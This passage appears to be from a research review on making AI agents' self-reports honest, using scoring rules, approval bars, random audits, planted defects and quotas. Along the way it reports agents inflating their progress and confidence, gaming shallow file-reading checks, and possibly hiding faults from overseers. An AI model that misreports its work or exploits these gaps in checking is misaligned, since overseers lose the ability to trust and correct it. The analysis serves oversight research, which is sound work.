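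The comparison is not entirely fair, because those people had many rounds to see how readers reacted, while the models sent a single message to a reader who did not exist. The instructions never mentioned a discount. One version also told the model that its goal was for the reader to choose the true level plus the bias, so the model could have just repeated that number. Llama-3.3-70B failed 14 of 15 questions about each side's goals, so its messages may not reflect any strategy. The other three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all well behind today's best.

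Hasani Balyani and colleagues also found that telling models to be honest or to maximize their own payoff made little difference to how informative their messages were. But a reader can correct for a constant exaggeration without losing information, so this measure does not show whether models exaggerated less when told to be honest.

This evidence fits a mixture of honest overconfidence and trained habit better than a deliberate response to discounting. The agents in OverclaimBench and SWE-chat inflated their reports even though nobody had told them to expect a skeptical reader. But some models clearly adapt to a grader or an audience, so agents might learn to compensate if overseers openly discount their reports.

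### Telling an agent about the discount

A search found no experiment in which researchers told AI agents how much a reader would discount their reports. Researchers could run one by giving an agent 200 files to review and interrupting it after it has opened 140, so that they know the true figure. They would then ask how many files it has read, telling it in different runs that the overseer will believe the figure, subtract 20 or 40 from it, or add 20.

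The last condition matters because any mention of a discount might suggest to the agent that exaggeration is normal. If the overseer adds 20, an agent that compensates would report 120, while an agent that took the mention only as permission to exaggerate would have no reason to report less than 140.

The instructions should also vary the agent's goal. If the goal is for the overseer to end up with the right figure, the agent should report 140, 160, 180 and 120 in the four conditions. If the goal is the highest possible estimate, a fixed adjustment should not change the report. It should also have no effect if the inflation comes from honest error or a fixed habit, and showing the agent its own log could then help to tell those two causes apart.

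If models recognize the setup as a test, researchers could instead train copies of a model to believe in different overseers, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. They could also train more copies, some against a grader that subtracts 20 points before applying a pass mark and others against a grader that doesn't, and then ask every copy for a report without mentioning a discount. If the copies trained against the discounting grader inflated more, that would show that a discount during training can cause inflation even in a model that was never told about it.

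## Can scoring and approval rules make reports reliable?

An overseer who eventually learns whether a claim was true can pay the agent for accuracy instead of guessing how much to discount its reports. The standard tool for stated probabilities is a *proper scoring rule*, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines as a payment whose expected value is highest when the agent reports what it believes.

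The best-known example is based on the Brier score. Suppose a coding agent says its repair will work with probability *r*. It loses (1 − *r*)² points if the repair works and *r*² points if it fails. An agent that puts the chance at 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 points if it says 0.7, and 0.25 if it says 0.9. In general, if the true chance is *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The agent's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if the report is honest.

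Some reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. If the agent instead lost 1 − *r* points when the repair worked and *r* points when it failed, an agent with 0.7 confidence in the repair would expect to lose 0.42 points by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score penalizes large exaggerations much more than small ones. Overstating a probability by 0.2 worsens the score by 0.04 points on average, while overstating it by 0.02 worsens it by 0.0004. A small outside benefit is therefore enough to make someone exaggerate slightly.

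Proper scoring also assumes that the agent has no other stake in the outcome. An engineer who will be fired if the repair fails may understate its chance of success, because a lower estimate pays more if it fails, which is when the engineer needs the money. Most scoring rules also assume that the agent cares only about its average payment. Paying the agent in chances to win a fixed prize removes the second assumption, but not the first.

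### When a high report also wins approval

Overseers often decide whether to let an agent go ahead based on the probability it states. The report then affects both the agent's score and its chance of approval, but only the score rewards honesty. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lauri Lovén and Sasu Tarkoma work out the consequences when the overseer announces an approval rule before the agent reports.

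Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 0.7 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 Brier points to each agent. An agent whose true chance is *p* will report a higher chance *r* to reach the bar if the expected penalty for exaggerating, (*r* − *p*)², is less than 0.04, so it will overstate its chance by up to 0.2. If the overseer sets the bar at 0.7, agents with a chance of 0.5 or more will be approved. To approve exactly those with a chance of 0.7 or more, the overseer must set the bar at 0.9.

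| True chance | Report with a bar at 0.7 | Report with a bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45, rejected | 0.45, rejected |
| 0.55 | 0.70, approved | 0.55, rejected |
| 0.65 | 0.70, approved | 0.65, rejected |
| 0.75 | 0.75, approved | 0.90, approved |
| 0.85 | 0.85, approved | 0.90, approved |
| 0.95 | 0.95, approved | 0.95, approved |

With the higher bar, every agent between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9. These reports are inflated, but the overseer makes the right decision every time. Unlike the overseer who promised to respond weakly, this one has little reason to abandon its rule once the reports arrive, because agents that report 0.9 or more deserve approval, those that report less than 0.7 don't, and nobody reports anything in between.

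The bar has to be 0.9 whether good agents are common or rare, because it is set so that an agent at exactly 0.7 is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. But the overseer needs to know how much approval is worth to the agents. If it is worth 0.01 points to some and 0.09 to others, a bar at 0.9 approves agents in the first group from 0.8 up and agents in the second from 0.6 up. A single bar can't sort both groups correctly, just as a single discount can't correct the reports of agents that inflate by different amounts.

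If approval is worth more than 0.09 points, even a bar at 1 is too low, because an agent at 0.7 would lose only 0.3² = 0.09 points by claiming certainty. If approval is worth 0.16 points, for example, a bar at 1 admits every agent at 0.6 or above.

The overseer could respond by approving only some of the agents that claim certainty. Approving 56% of them at random reduces the average value of the claim from 0.16 to 0.09 points, so agents below 0.7 no longer claim certainty. However, the overseer then turns away 44% of the good agents. Lovén and Tarkoma show that no rule that rejects nearly all agents below 0.7 does better, but they leave open whether admitting some of those agents would.

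These calculations assume that the overseer scores every report, even on work it rejects. It can often run a rejected code change in a test copy, but it can't find out how a cancelled operation would have gone. If the overseer scores only approved work, an agent at 0.8 loses 0.16 points on average even when it tells the truth. That is more than the 0.04 it gains from approval, so the agent would rather have its work rejected.

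Whether the inflation matters depends on who else uses the report. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast an approval gate, which discards the report after the decision, with a triage score that a doctor also reads. If true chances are evenly spread, repairs reported at exactly 0.9 work 80% of the time. Someone who knows the rule can correct the 0.9 to 0.8, but can't tell which of these repairs have a 0.7 chance of working and which have a 0.9 chance. Insurance premiums based on the reports, or forecasts averaged across several agents, would have the same problem.

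A reader who doesn't know the rule has to detect the inflation from outcomes, and detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

### How steep must the rule be?

Agents still exaggerate under a gentler rule, in which the overseer approves each agent with a probability equal to its report, so that a report of 0.6 wins approval 60% of the time. If approval is worth 0.04, every agent below the top of the scale exaggerates by just 0.02. The overseer can subtract this to recover each agent's true chance of success, but it approves an agent with a 50% chance of success 52% of the time.

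If some rule can sort agents perfectly, no straight-line rule of this kind is best for the overseer. Separating agents just above 0.7 from those just below it requires approval to rise sharply somewhere. That rise encourages agents near the cutoff to exaggerate, so the overseer's own best rule causes the inflation.

The approval probability doesn't need to jump suddenly, though. In the example, it could rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9. An agent at 0.75 would still report 0.9, and an agent at 0.69 would still tell the truth.

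That rule raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points for each additional 0.01 in the report, which is the minimum for a linear increase here. Suppose the chance instead rises from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.9, half as steeply. Agents then exaggerate by no more than 0.1, because going further would lose them more than they gain. An agent at 0.65 reports 0.75 and is approved a quarter of the time, while one at 0.7 is approved half the time. Only agents at 0.8 or above are sure of approval.

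Lovén and Tarkoma call this minimum the *critical slope*. For the Brier score, it is 2 divided by the largest exaggeration that approval is worth, here 2/0.2 = 10. Falling slightly short of it does little harm, since for small shortfalls the overseer's loss grows roughly with the cube of the shortfall.

### Charging for approval

The overseer can restore honest reports by deducting points equal to the value agents place on approval. In the example, it would approve every report of 0.7 or more and deduct 0.04 points for each approval. Agents then gain nothing from approval, so the Brier score alone determines what they report.

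In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, every rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to a proper score minus such a charge. When a suitable bar exists, the overseer already decides correctly, so the charge makes reports honest without improving decisions. When approval is worth more than 0.09 points, the charge does improve decisions, because honest reports let the overseer distinguish agents that no bar could separate.

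The charge has to be accurate. If it were 0.03 points instead of 0.04, approval would still be worth 0.01, and agents whose chances are between 0.6 and 0.7 would claim 0.7. If it were 0.05, agents between 0.7 and 0.8 would understate their chances to avoid approval. Charging may also be impossible in practice, because an AI agent has no money and the people who approve or reject its actions may not control its training rewards.

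An overseer who controls the scoring and approval rules can make approval less valuable relative to accuracy. Quadrupling the weight on the Brier score reduces the value of approval from 0.04 to 0.01 points. The largest worthwhile exaggeration then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the correct approval bar falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Would a different score help?

The choice of score affects how much agents inflate. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, so the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited. Some approval bar below 1 therefore always works, however valuable approval is. If the overseer wants to approve only agents whose honest report would be at least 0.6, and approval is worth 0.04 points on either score, the bar should be 0.80 with the Brier score and 0.73 with the logarithmic score. In both cases, agents whose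 honest report would fall between 0.6 and the bar still inflate to reach it.

*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026), a companion paper, examines the case where the agent gets no reward for approval. The agent reports how well informed it is, and the overseer scores the report with a rule from another family of proper scoring rules. Honesty is then the best policy for every agent, whatever the overseer believes about the agent beforehand, which follows directly from the definition of a proper score.

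The paper's new contribution is to measure how firmly the score discourages one kind of misreport. It calculates the ratio of the effects that would destabilize honest reporting to those that stabilize it. A ratio below 1 leaves a margin of safety. The ratio stays below about 0.73 when the scored outcome has two, three or four dimensions. With five dimensions, the margin depends on the exact score. With six or seven, honesty remains optimal, but the margin disappeared in every case tested.

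Lovén explicitly excludes agents with incentives other than the score. The results therefore support scoring reports when they affect only the agent's score, but they don't show that a well-chosen score keeps reports reliable when the agent is also rewarded for winning approval.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Soviet factory managers had reason to forecast less output than they could produce, because a low target was easier to beat. A 1971 reform let them choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones. Weitzman analyzed this scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

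Suppose a manager receives 0.5 for each unit forecast, plus 0.2 for each unit produced above the forecast, and loses 0.8 for each unit short. The table shows the resulting bonus.

| Actual output | Forecast 40 | Forecast 60 | Forecast 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 60 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| 80 | 28 | 34 | 40 |

A manager who knows that output will be 60 earns the most by forecasting 60. Forecasting 40 reduces the pay for the last 20 units, and forecasting 80 brings a penalty larger than the extra bonus. With these rates, the scheme amounts to paying 0.5 for each unit produced and deducting 0.3 for each unit by which the forecast was wrong, so producing more always raises the manager's pay, whatever the forecast.

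Accurate forecasting is optimal as long as the rate for extra units is lower than the rate for forecast units, and the penalty rate for missing units is higher than both. Soviet guidelines required the forecast rate to differ from each of the other two by at least 30%.

When output is uncertain, the best forecast is one that the manager will meet with probability

(penalty rate − forecast rate)/(penalty rate − extra rate)

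Here that is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, so the manager should forecast the median. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 1.4 would raise the probability to 75% and make the forecast more cautious. An overseer can choose how cautious forecasts are, but needs to remember that choice when reading them. Managers who dislike risk will forecast lower still.

Weitzman suggested basing the rates on what output is worth to the economy. A unit promised in advance is usually worth more than an unexpected one, since other factories can plan around it. If a promised unit isn't delivered, production elsewhere can stop. The penalty may also encourage managers to work harder to meet a target they would otherwise miss.

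The scheme's main weakness is that planners may use the results to raise later targets. The scheme measures forecasts from a starting target set by the planners. If a manager forecasts and produces 60 units instead of 40, this year's bonus rises by 10. But if planners then raise next year's starting target by 20 units, next year's bonus falls by 0.5 × 20 = 10, which cancels the gain. If the higher target lasts longer, the manager ends up worse off for having revealed what the factory could do.

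Weitzman left this *ratchet effect* out of the model, though he expected it to be weaker when planners fixed the terms for five years. Snowberger's (1977) comment, also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyze how planners and firms would respond to each other over two periods. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect for the scheme's failure in practice. This explanation is brief, but it fits the incentives.

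The same payments could work for an AI agent that forecasts how many files it will review by a deadline, but only if the overseer counts the reviewed files from a log. If the agent reported both numbers, it could forecast 200 files and then claim to have reviewed 200.

### How British energy regulators used menus

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, faced the reverse of the Soviet problem. Gas and electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much they may spend and lets them keep part of any savings. A company that persuades Ofgem its costs will be higher than it really expects can then spend what it expected to and keep part of the difference.

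Ofgem tried to prevent this with a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. A company that forecast low costs received a larger upfront payment and kept a larger share of any savings, but also bore a larger share of any overspending. The table, from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), shows the rewards for electricity and gas transmission companies. All amounts are percentages of Ofgem's own estimate of the company's costs.

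| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

In each row, the accurate forecast earns the most or loses the least, but the differences are tiny. A company that expects to spend 110 gives up only 0.12 by forecasting 120, about 0.1% of its spending.

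Ofgem (2018) concluded that the menu had not fully worked. Over successive price controls, companies had forecast higher costs than they incurred, even though accurate forecasts would have earned them more. Nearly all the companies wanted to keep the menu, and argued that specific circumstances had made their costs lower than expected. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the savings could reflect real improvements in efficiency.

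One possible explanation is that a high forecast could raise the regulator's estimate. Suppose the company that expects to spend 110 forecasts 120 instead, and this raises Ofgem's estimate by 1%. The company gains about 0.5 from the higher estimate and loses only 0.12 from the inaccurate forecast. As with approval, the forecast then affects the company's income in two ways, and only one of them rewards accuracy. Ofgem worried about this influence but didn't measure how much of the inflation it caused.

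Under Ofgem's menu for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million earned £0.3 million less than it would have with an accurate forecast. Ofgem considered a stronger version that would have raised this difference to £2 million. One respondent warned that companies might then avoid risky ways of saving money, for fear of spending less than they had forecast.

The water regulator, Ofwat, used another option, letting companies keep more of their savings if they forecast lower costs. This was meant to encourage ambitious forecasts, but it didn't always reward accurate ones. In Ofgem's example, a company that spends 90 against an estimate of 100 earns 6.0 if it forecasts 90 but 6.5 if it forecasts 80. A company that spends 100 earns nothing extra whatever it forecasts. Ofgem also asked whether companies would forecast low costs if the regulator might use those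 forecasts to reduce their allowances.

Ofgem eventually chose to rely less on forecasts where it had better information. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), which set out the approach for price controls starting in 2021, separates costs that Ofgem can estimate with confidence, for instance from past spending or similar companies, from those it can't. Under the proposed rates, companies would keep 50% of any savings on the first kind and 15% on the second. If 60% of a company's allowed costs are of the first kind, its overall share would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36%.

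The lower share makes it less profitable to inflate forecasts that Ofgem can't check well. But it also gives companies less reason to save money later, and Ofgem said there was no exact way to find the best balance.

Ofgem also planned to penalize companies by 10% of any poorly justified costs that it removed from the uncertain part of their plans. It saw no need for this penalty where it had a good independent estimate, because it could use that estimate instead of an inflated forecast. Companies that forecast less than the estimate would receive a reward, because their lower forecasts could help Ofgem set allowances for other companies. These estimates weren't wholly independent, because they could draw on figures the companies had submitted.

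### Training models to report honestly

Developers can build a proper score into a model's training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating that probability.

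The logarithmic score would be risky here, even though it is proper. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct would earn −0.23 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Under the Brier score, the first answer would earn 0.01 on average and the second 0, so the model would still have an incentive to try to answer correctly.

Damani and colleagues found that this training greatly improved calibration without making answers less accurate, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, made calibration worse. The extra point for a correct answer didn't encourage exaggeration because it didn't depend on the stated confidence.

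A reward for approval would be different because it depends on the stated confidence itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent facing an approval bar can't always choose the most useful action, state its confidence honestly and act without permission. When it is unsure of the best action, it has to ask for permission, exaggerate its confidence or choose an easier task, such as a superficial patch that will probably pass instead of a thorough repair that might not. An overseer who checks only whether confidence matches success would miss the switch to an easier task.

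Training might also produce no inflation for a long time and then a lot of it suddenly. With a sharp bar at 0.9, a model at 0.7 does best by reporting honestly as long as approval is worth less than 0.04 points. Once approval is worth slightly more, its best report jumps to 0.9. A developer who gradually increases the reward for working independently might therefore get little warning before reports become inflated.

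Lovén and colleagues tested their theory by having language models write several answers and selecting the one with the highest combined reward for accuracy and approval. The results supported all five hypotheses across 540 configurations and were replicated with two more model families. Because the selection favored reports that would win approval, the experiment is better evidence that selection can pick out inflated reports than that models learn to write them.

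They suggest separating the two roles, so that one part of the system does the work and a critic reports the chance of success. The critic's reward would depend only on the accuracy of its reports, so it would gain nothing from approval. The critic would need as much information about the work as the part that did it, which may be hard to arrange.

The critic would also have to be very accurate near the approval threshold. If its errors were ten times smaller, its average Brier penalty would fall about a hundredfold, but the number of tasks it wrongly approves would fall only about tenfold. A critic with an excellent Brier score could therefore still approve a worrying number of bad tasks.

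OpenAI has tried a similar separation within a single model. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a *confession*, an account of whether the model had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer.

When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. The tests covered invented facts, ignored instructions, attempts to cheat the grader and scheming, in situations that differed from those in training.

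This method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. That is plausible when the grader can recognize a false confession, for example by comparing it with a log. If the grader can't, a convincing denial may earn as much as an admission. The model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed.

The separation could fail once people use confessions to make decisions. Suppose an overseer rejects any work in which the model confesses a fault, and the developer later trains the model on which work was accepted. Admitting a fault would then reduce the model's reward, and the model would have a reason to hide it.

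## How much checking keeps reports honest?

Scores and penalties only work if the overseer finds out what was true. That takes effort, because somebody has to read the log, rerun the tests or repeat the review. An overseer who can't check everything can check some reports at random, so that the risk of a check discourages lying.

Checking every report at the same rate works badly. Suppose the overseer grades agents from 0 to 1, checks 30% of reports, believes the rest, and gives 0 to anyone it catches lying. A false claim of 1 then earns 0.7 on average, so every agent below 0.7 gains by claiming 1. A higher claim earns more if it isn't checked, so the overseer needs to check high claims more often.

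### The cheapest audit rule

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how much more often. Their example is a home exam where students report their own scores and the teacher can retest a few of them in class. Every agent receives at least a floor grade *F*, and the overseer never checks reports at or below it. It checks a report *r* above the floor with probability

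*q* = (*r* − *F*)/(*r* + *P*)

Honest agents keep the grade they reported. A liar who is caught gets −*P*, so *P* is the penalty beyond losing the grade. With *F* = 0.5 and *P* = 0, the overseer needs to check 17% of reports of 0.6 and 44% of reports of 0.9. With *P* = 1, it needs to check only 21% of reports of 0.9.

A liar who claims *r* gets *r* if nobody checks and −*P* otherwise, which on average is

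(1 − *q*)*r* − *qP* = *r* − *q*(*r* + *P*) = *F*

Every lie above the floor therefore yields exactly *F* on average, however large it is. An agent at 0.7 gets 0.7 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying. An agent at 0.3 gets 0.5 either way, so it is indifferent between the two. To make it prefer honesty, the overseer has to check slightly more often than the formula requires.

A flat penalty doesn't normally discourage larger lies, but here the rising chance of a check does.

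Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better if honesty must always be optimal, honest agents must never get less than they deserve, and penalties can't exceed *P*. Let *F* be the most that a liar can expect. An agent at 0 could get *F* by lying, so the overseer must give it at least *F* for telling the truth. The overseer must also give at least *r* for an unchecked report of *r*, so to hold liars down to *F*, it must check that report at least at the rate given by the formula.

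The floor reduces the number of checks but makes grades less accurate, because agents below it get higher grades than they deserve. The table applies the rule to evenly spread levels.

| Floor | Average excess in grades | Share checked, no penalty | Share checked, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2% | 1% |

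A floor adds little undeserved credit overall if few agents are below it. For scores distributed like those on the SAT, the teacher could retest 20% of students and keep the average excess under 5% of the grade, with no extra penalty. Meir and colleagues apply the rule to American income tax, treating the share of income people keep as their grade. Nobody in their data owed more than 40% of their income, so a floor of 0.6 gives nobody an undeserved tax cut. With that floor, the authorities would have to audit 30% of taxpayers.

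The overseer needs to know how levels are distributed to choose a good floor, but not to keep agents honest. It can also set each agent's floor from the other agents' reports, so that no agent can change its own floor by changing its report. With 100 agents, this adds at most 0.01 to the average excess.

### When a check can be wrong

A student who deserves 0.9 may score 0.8 on the retest and, under the rule above, lose the whole grade for an honest report. Meir and colleagues therefore propose different rules for noisy checks. These rules treat honest agents fairly only on average.

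In the simplest, the overseer checks a report *r* with probability *r*. Unchecked agents get *r* + 1/4, and an agent that scores *s* on the check gets 2*s* − 3/4. If the agent's true level is *t* and its check scores average *t*, its expected grade is

1/4 + *t*² − (*r* − *t*)²

The last term is the Brier score's penalty for misreporting, so honesty is best. An agent at 0.7 expects 0.74 if it reports honestly and 0.70 if it claims 0.9.

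An honest agent's grade depends a lot on luck, though. The honest agent at 0.7 gets 0.95 if nobody checks it and 0.65 if a check confirms its report exactly. A very bad result on the check could lower its grade to −0.75. With evenly spread levels, the overseer checks half of all agents and still overgrades by 1/12 on average. Allowing grades as low as −3.75 would halve the number of checks without changing that excess, but grades would depend even more on luck.

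Meir and colleagues show that if an overseer grades the agents it checks with the quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule, and gives the rest the grade they claim, agents stay honest only if the overseer checks everyone, because unchecked agents gain from exaggerating. They suspect that if grades can't go below zero, an overseer with noisy checks can do no better than choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

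### Why check reports that are always true?

These rules depend on the overseer carrying out the checks it announced. But if the threat of checks works, every report is true and the checks find no lies. An overseer who has to spend time or money on them would rather skip them, and agents who expect this will start lying again.

Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, study an overseer who can't commit to checking. The agent wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. After reading the agent's claim, the overseer can pay to learn whether it is true, but a check that finds it false doesn't reveal the true level. There are no fines, so the only possible penalty for lying is a lower estimate.

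In one of their examples, levels are evenly spread and a check costs as much as an estimate that misses by 0.29. The agents behave as follows:

| True level | Claim | Estimate if unchecked | Estimate if checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | "at least half done" (false) | 0.54 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | "between a quarter and half done" | 0.375 | Never checked |
| 1/2 to 1 | "at least half done" (true) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

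One in three claims of "at least half done" is false, which is just enough to make checking them worthwhile. If an agent's payoff is the overseer's estimate, the overseer checks 40% of these claims. A liar then expects an estimate of 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375, the same as it would get from the middle claim.

Some lying has to persist in this model. If nobody lied, the overseer would stop checking, and without checks the claims would convey nothing. Sadakane and Tam prove that in the overseer's best equilibrium, the information from each check is worth exactly what the check costs. The overseer gains only by deterring agents in the middle from claiming to be better than they are. When levels are evenly spread, fewer than one agent in ten lies in that equilibrium, whatever a check costs.

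How well checks deter lying depends heavily on what they reveal. If a check shows only that a claim is false, an agent at 0.45 that falsely claims to be at least half done risks an estimate of 0.125, because the overseer takes it for one of the usual liars. If the check revealed the agent's true level, the overseer would estimate 0.45 and the agent would lose nothing by lying. Every agent would then exaggerate, and the overseer would have to check either everything or nothing. An overseer who reads an agent's log and merely replaces the false figure with the correct one has this problem, and would also have to penalize lying to deter it.

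Outside the model, an overseer can make its promise to check reports easier to keep. A script could select reports at random and check them without asking anyone, or the overseer could assign the checks to a separate auditor with its own budget. Sadakane and Tam describe a 2021 model by Levkun in which an independent fact-checker who can commit in advance does best to check everything if checking takes few resources, and nothing otherwise. Developers have a further reason to carry out the checks during training, because a policy that nobody applies doesn't affect the rewards a model learns from.

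### Checks planted in advance

The overseer can also commit to checking by building the check into the task. The overseer then spends the resources for it before the report arrives, so skipping it later would save little.

Psychologists have checked self-reports by asking about things that do not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names, events and other items, 30 of which were invented. Suppose two people each claim to know 80% of the real items, but one also claims 10% of the invented items and the other claims 60%. The first evidently knows more, and the second is readier to claim familiarity. The researchers used both kinds of item to score knowledge and this readiness separately.

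People claimed less when Paulhus and colleagues warned them that some items were invented. The test still worked, since narcissists still claimed more than other people by about the same margin. An overseer can therefore announce that it plants checks, as long as it doesn't identify them. In another experiment, people claimed more when told to make a good impression than when told to be honest, even though they had been warned.

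Planted items work best when they concern something the agent expects a reward for. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019), 252 people answered once honestly and once as if applying for a job. When they answered as applicants, their false claims rose by 0.75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the method detects faking. One study that found little evidence that it does used academic items in an application for a retail job.

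Dunlop and colleagues also tested whether false claims predict later behavior. They paid 259 online workers a dollar per opinion on political proposals and told them to skip any they knew too little about. Those who had claimed more knowledge when applying were more likely to give an opinion on a proposal the researchers had made up. But their opinions on obscure real proposals were no worse than other people's, so the planted items were a better guide to honesty than to the quality of the work.

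AI models also claim knowledge of invented things. Jung and Gonen (2026) made up over 60,000 plausible terms and names for *PhantomBench*, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six small open models accepted these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but gave an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. An overseer might therefore learn more by asking an agent what it found in a file that doesn't exist than by asking whether the file exists. Web search often helps models recognize that a term is invented, and an agent that can list the files in a folder could as easily see that the file isn't there.

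A model that explains an invented term may be making an honest mistake, since models can make up a meaning without trying to impress anyone. A low rate of false claims can also be misleading, because the models that most often declined to explain invented terms also tended to decline more often when the terms were real and common. A test therefore needs both invented and real terms.

Planted checks are useful only if agents treat them like real cases. Jung and Gonen found some evidence that models do. The rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented terms correlated strongly with their rate for rare real terms (0.76), and much less with their rate for common ones (0.32).

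In a file review, the overseer can plant a defect instead of a question. Smyth and colleagues first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the problem. In the full reviews, agents that had read all the evidence for a defect reported it 83% of the time, compared with 2% for those that hadn't. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there's a 50% chance that an agent read all the evidence. That chance rises to 98% if the agent reports the defect and falls to 15% if it doesn't.

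Punishing agents for every missed defect would still be a mistake. Even agents that had opened every file missed many defects, and those that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, more than any other group. Penalizing every miss would therefore punish honest agents the most. The overseer should count a miss against an agent only if it claimed to have read the relevant files, and should plant several defects before drawing conclusions. An agent that has read all the evidence for two defects would miss both about 3% of the time if the misses are independent, but they may not be, because some collections of files are harder to review than others.

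### Which self-reports can the overseer check?

**Progress** is the easiest to check. A script can quickly count the files an agent opened, so the overseer can check every report and set the floor at zero. It is harder to make the check match the claim. In 18% of the runs that passed Smyth and colleagues' one-line test for every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Agents rewarded in training for passing such a test might learn to read only one line of each file.

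Checks on **confidence** are always noisy, because a repair either works or fails whatever its chances were. Under Meir and colleagues' simplest rule for noisy checks, an agent that honestly reports 70% confidence gets 1.25 if a check shows the repair works and −0.75 if it shows the repair doesn't. The effect of luck averages out over many repairs.

Finding out how much an agent inflates its confidence takes longer. Suppose its claims of 90% come true only 80% of the time. An overseer needs roughly 70 independent results to have a four-in-five chance of noticing this while wrongly accusing an accurate agent no more than one time in twenty. If the overseer checks only one claim in ten, the agent will have made about 700 such claims by then. If the agent cares about its average grade, though, random checks can deter it from exaggerating well before the overseer has enough results to measure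 the exaggeration.

**Safety** is the hardest to check, because a test can miss a fault. Suppose an agent falsely claims that a program is perfectly safe, and the program fails in one run out of a thousand. A check of 100 random runs would expose the fault only about 10% of the time. With a floor of 0.5 and no extra penalty, the overseer has to catch a false claim of 1 at least half the time to deter it. Even checking every report would fall far short of that, so the overseer would need to add a penalty more than four times the value of a perfect grade. An honest agent that had overlooked the fault would risk the same penalty, so agents might refuse to call anything safe.

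Trust can also make safety checks less credible. Sadakane and Tam show that an overseer who already expects a high level has little reason to check, because few agents are likely to be lying. If it expects an average level of 0.9, it will check only if the loss from each check is smaller than the loss from an estimate that is off by 0.3. At an expected level of 0.99, that error falls to about 0.1. The calculation assumes that losses grow with the square of the error, but a missed safety fault may do much more damage than that, which would justify more checking. Even so, a long record without accidents could persuade an overseer to stop checking just when an agent has the most to gain from a false report.

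## Can the form of the report limit inflation?

Scores, penalties and audits apply to a report after the agent has written it. An overseer can also restrict what the agent may write, so that making a strong claim requires the agent to give up something it wants to keep or to provide proof.

### Rationing the top claim

Suppose an agent usually finishes about three of every ten tasks by the deadline but reports all ten as "fully done". The overseer then limits it to three such reports for every ten tasks. If the agent uses one of them on an unfinished task, it has one fewer for the tasks it finished.

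In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that quotas of this kind work for a wide range of decisions. Their agents report private preferences, not progress. In one example, two people vote on an issue that each may care about a little or a lot. In a single vote, both would always claim to care a lot. If they vote on two issues and may claim to care a lot about only one, they have no reason to lie about which matters more to them. With more decisions, agents have to make each claim as often as it should be true on average, and the overseer treats every claim as true. Robert Townsend had applied the same idea to risk sharing in 1982, limiting how often someone could claim to have had a bad year.

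The quota forces some false labels. If each task has an independent 30% chance of being done, exactly three out of ten are done only 27% of the time. When five are done, two go without the label. When only one is done, the agent has two spare claims and will probably use them. On average, 11% of tasks are mislabeled. This falls to 3.7% with 30 claims for 100 tasks, and to 1.2% with 300 claims for 1,000 tasks. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, the share of forced lies shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the number of decisions.

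An agent that earns the same amount for every task it calls done gains nothing by using its three claims on unfinished tasks. Even a slight risk of exposure is then enough to make it choose finished tasks. Without the quota, the risk would have to outweigh the whole payment for a claim to stop the agent from making a false one.

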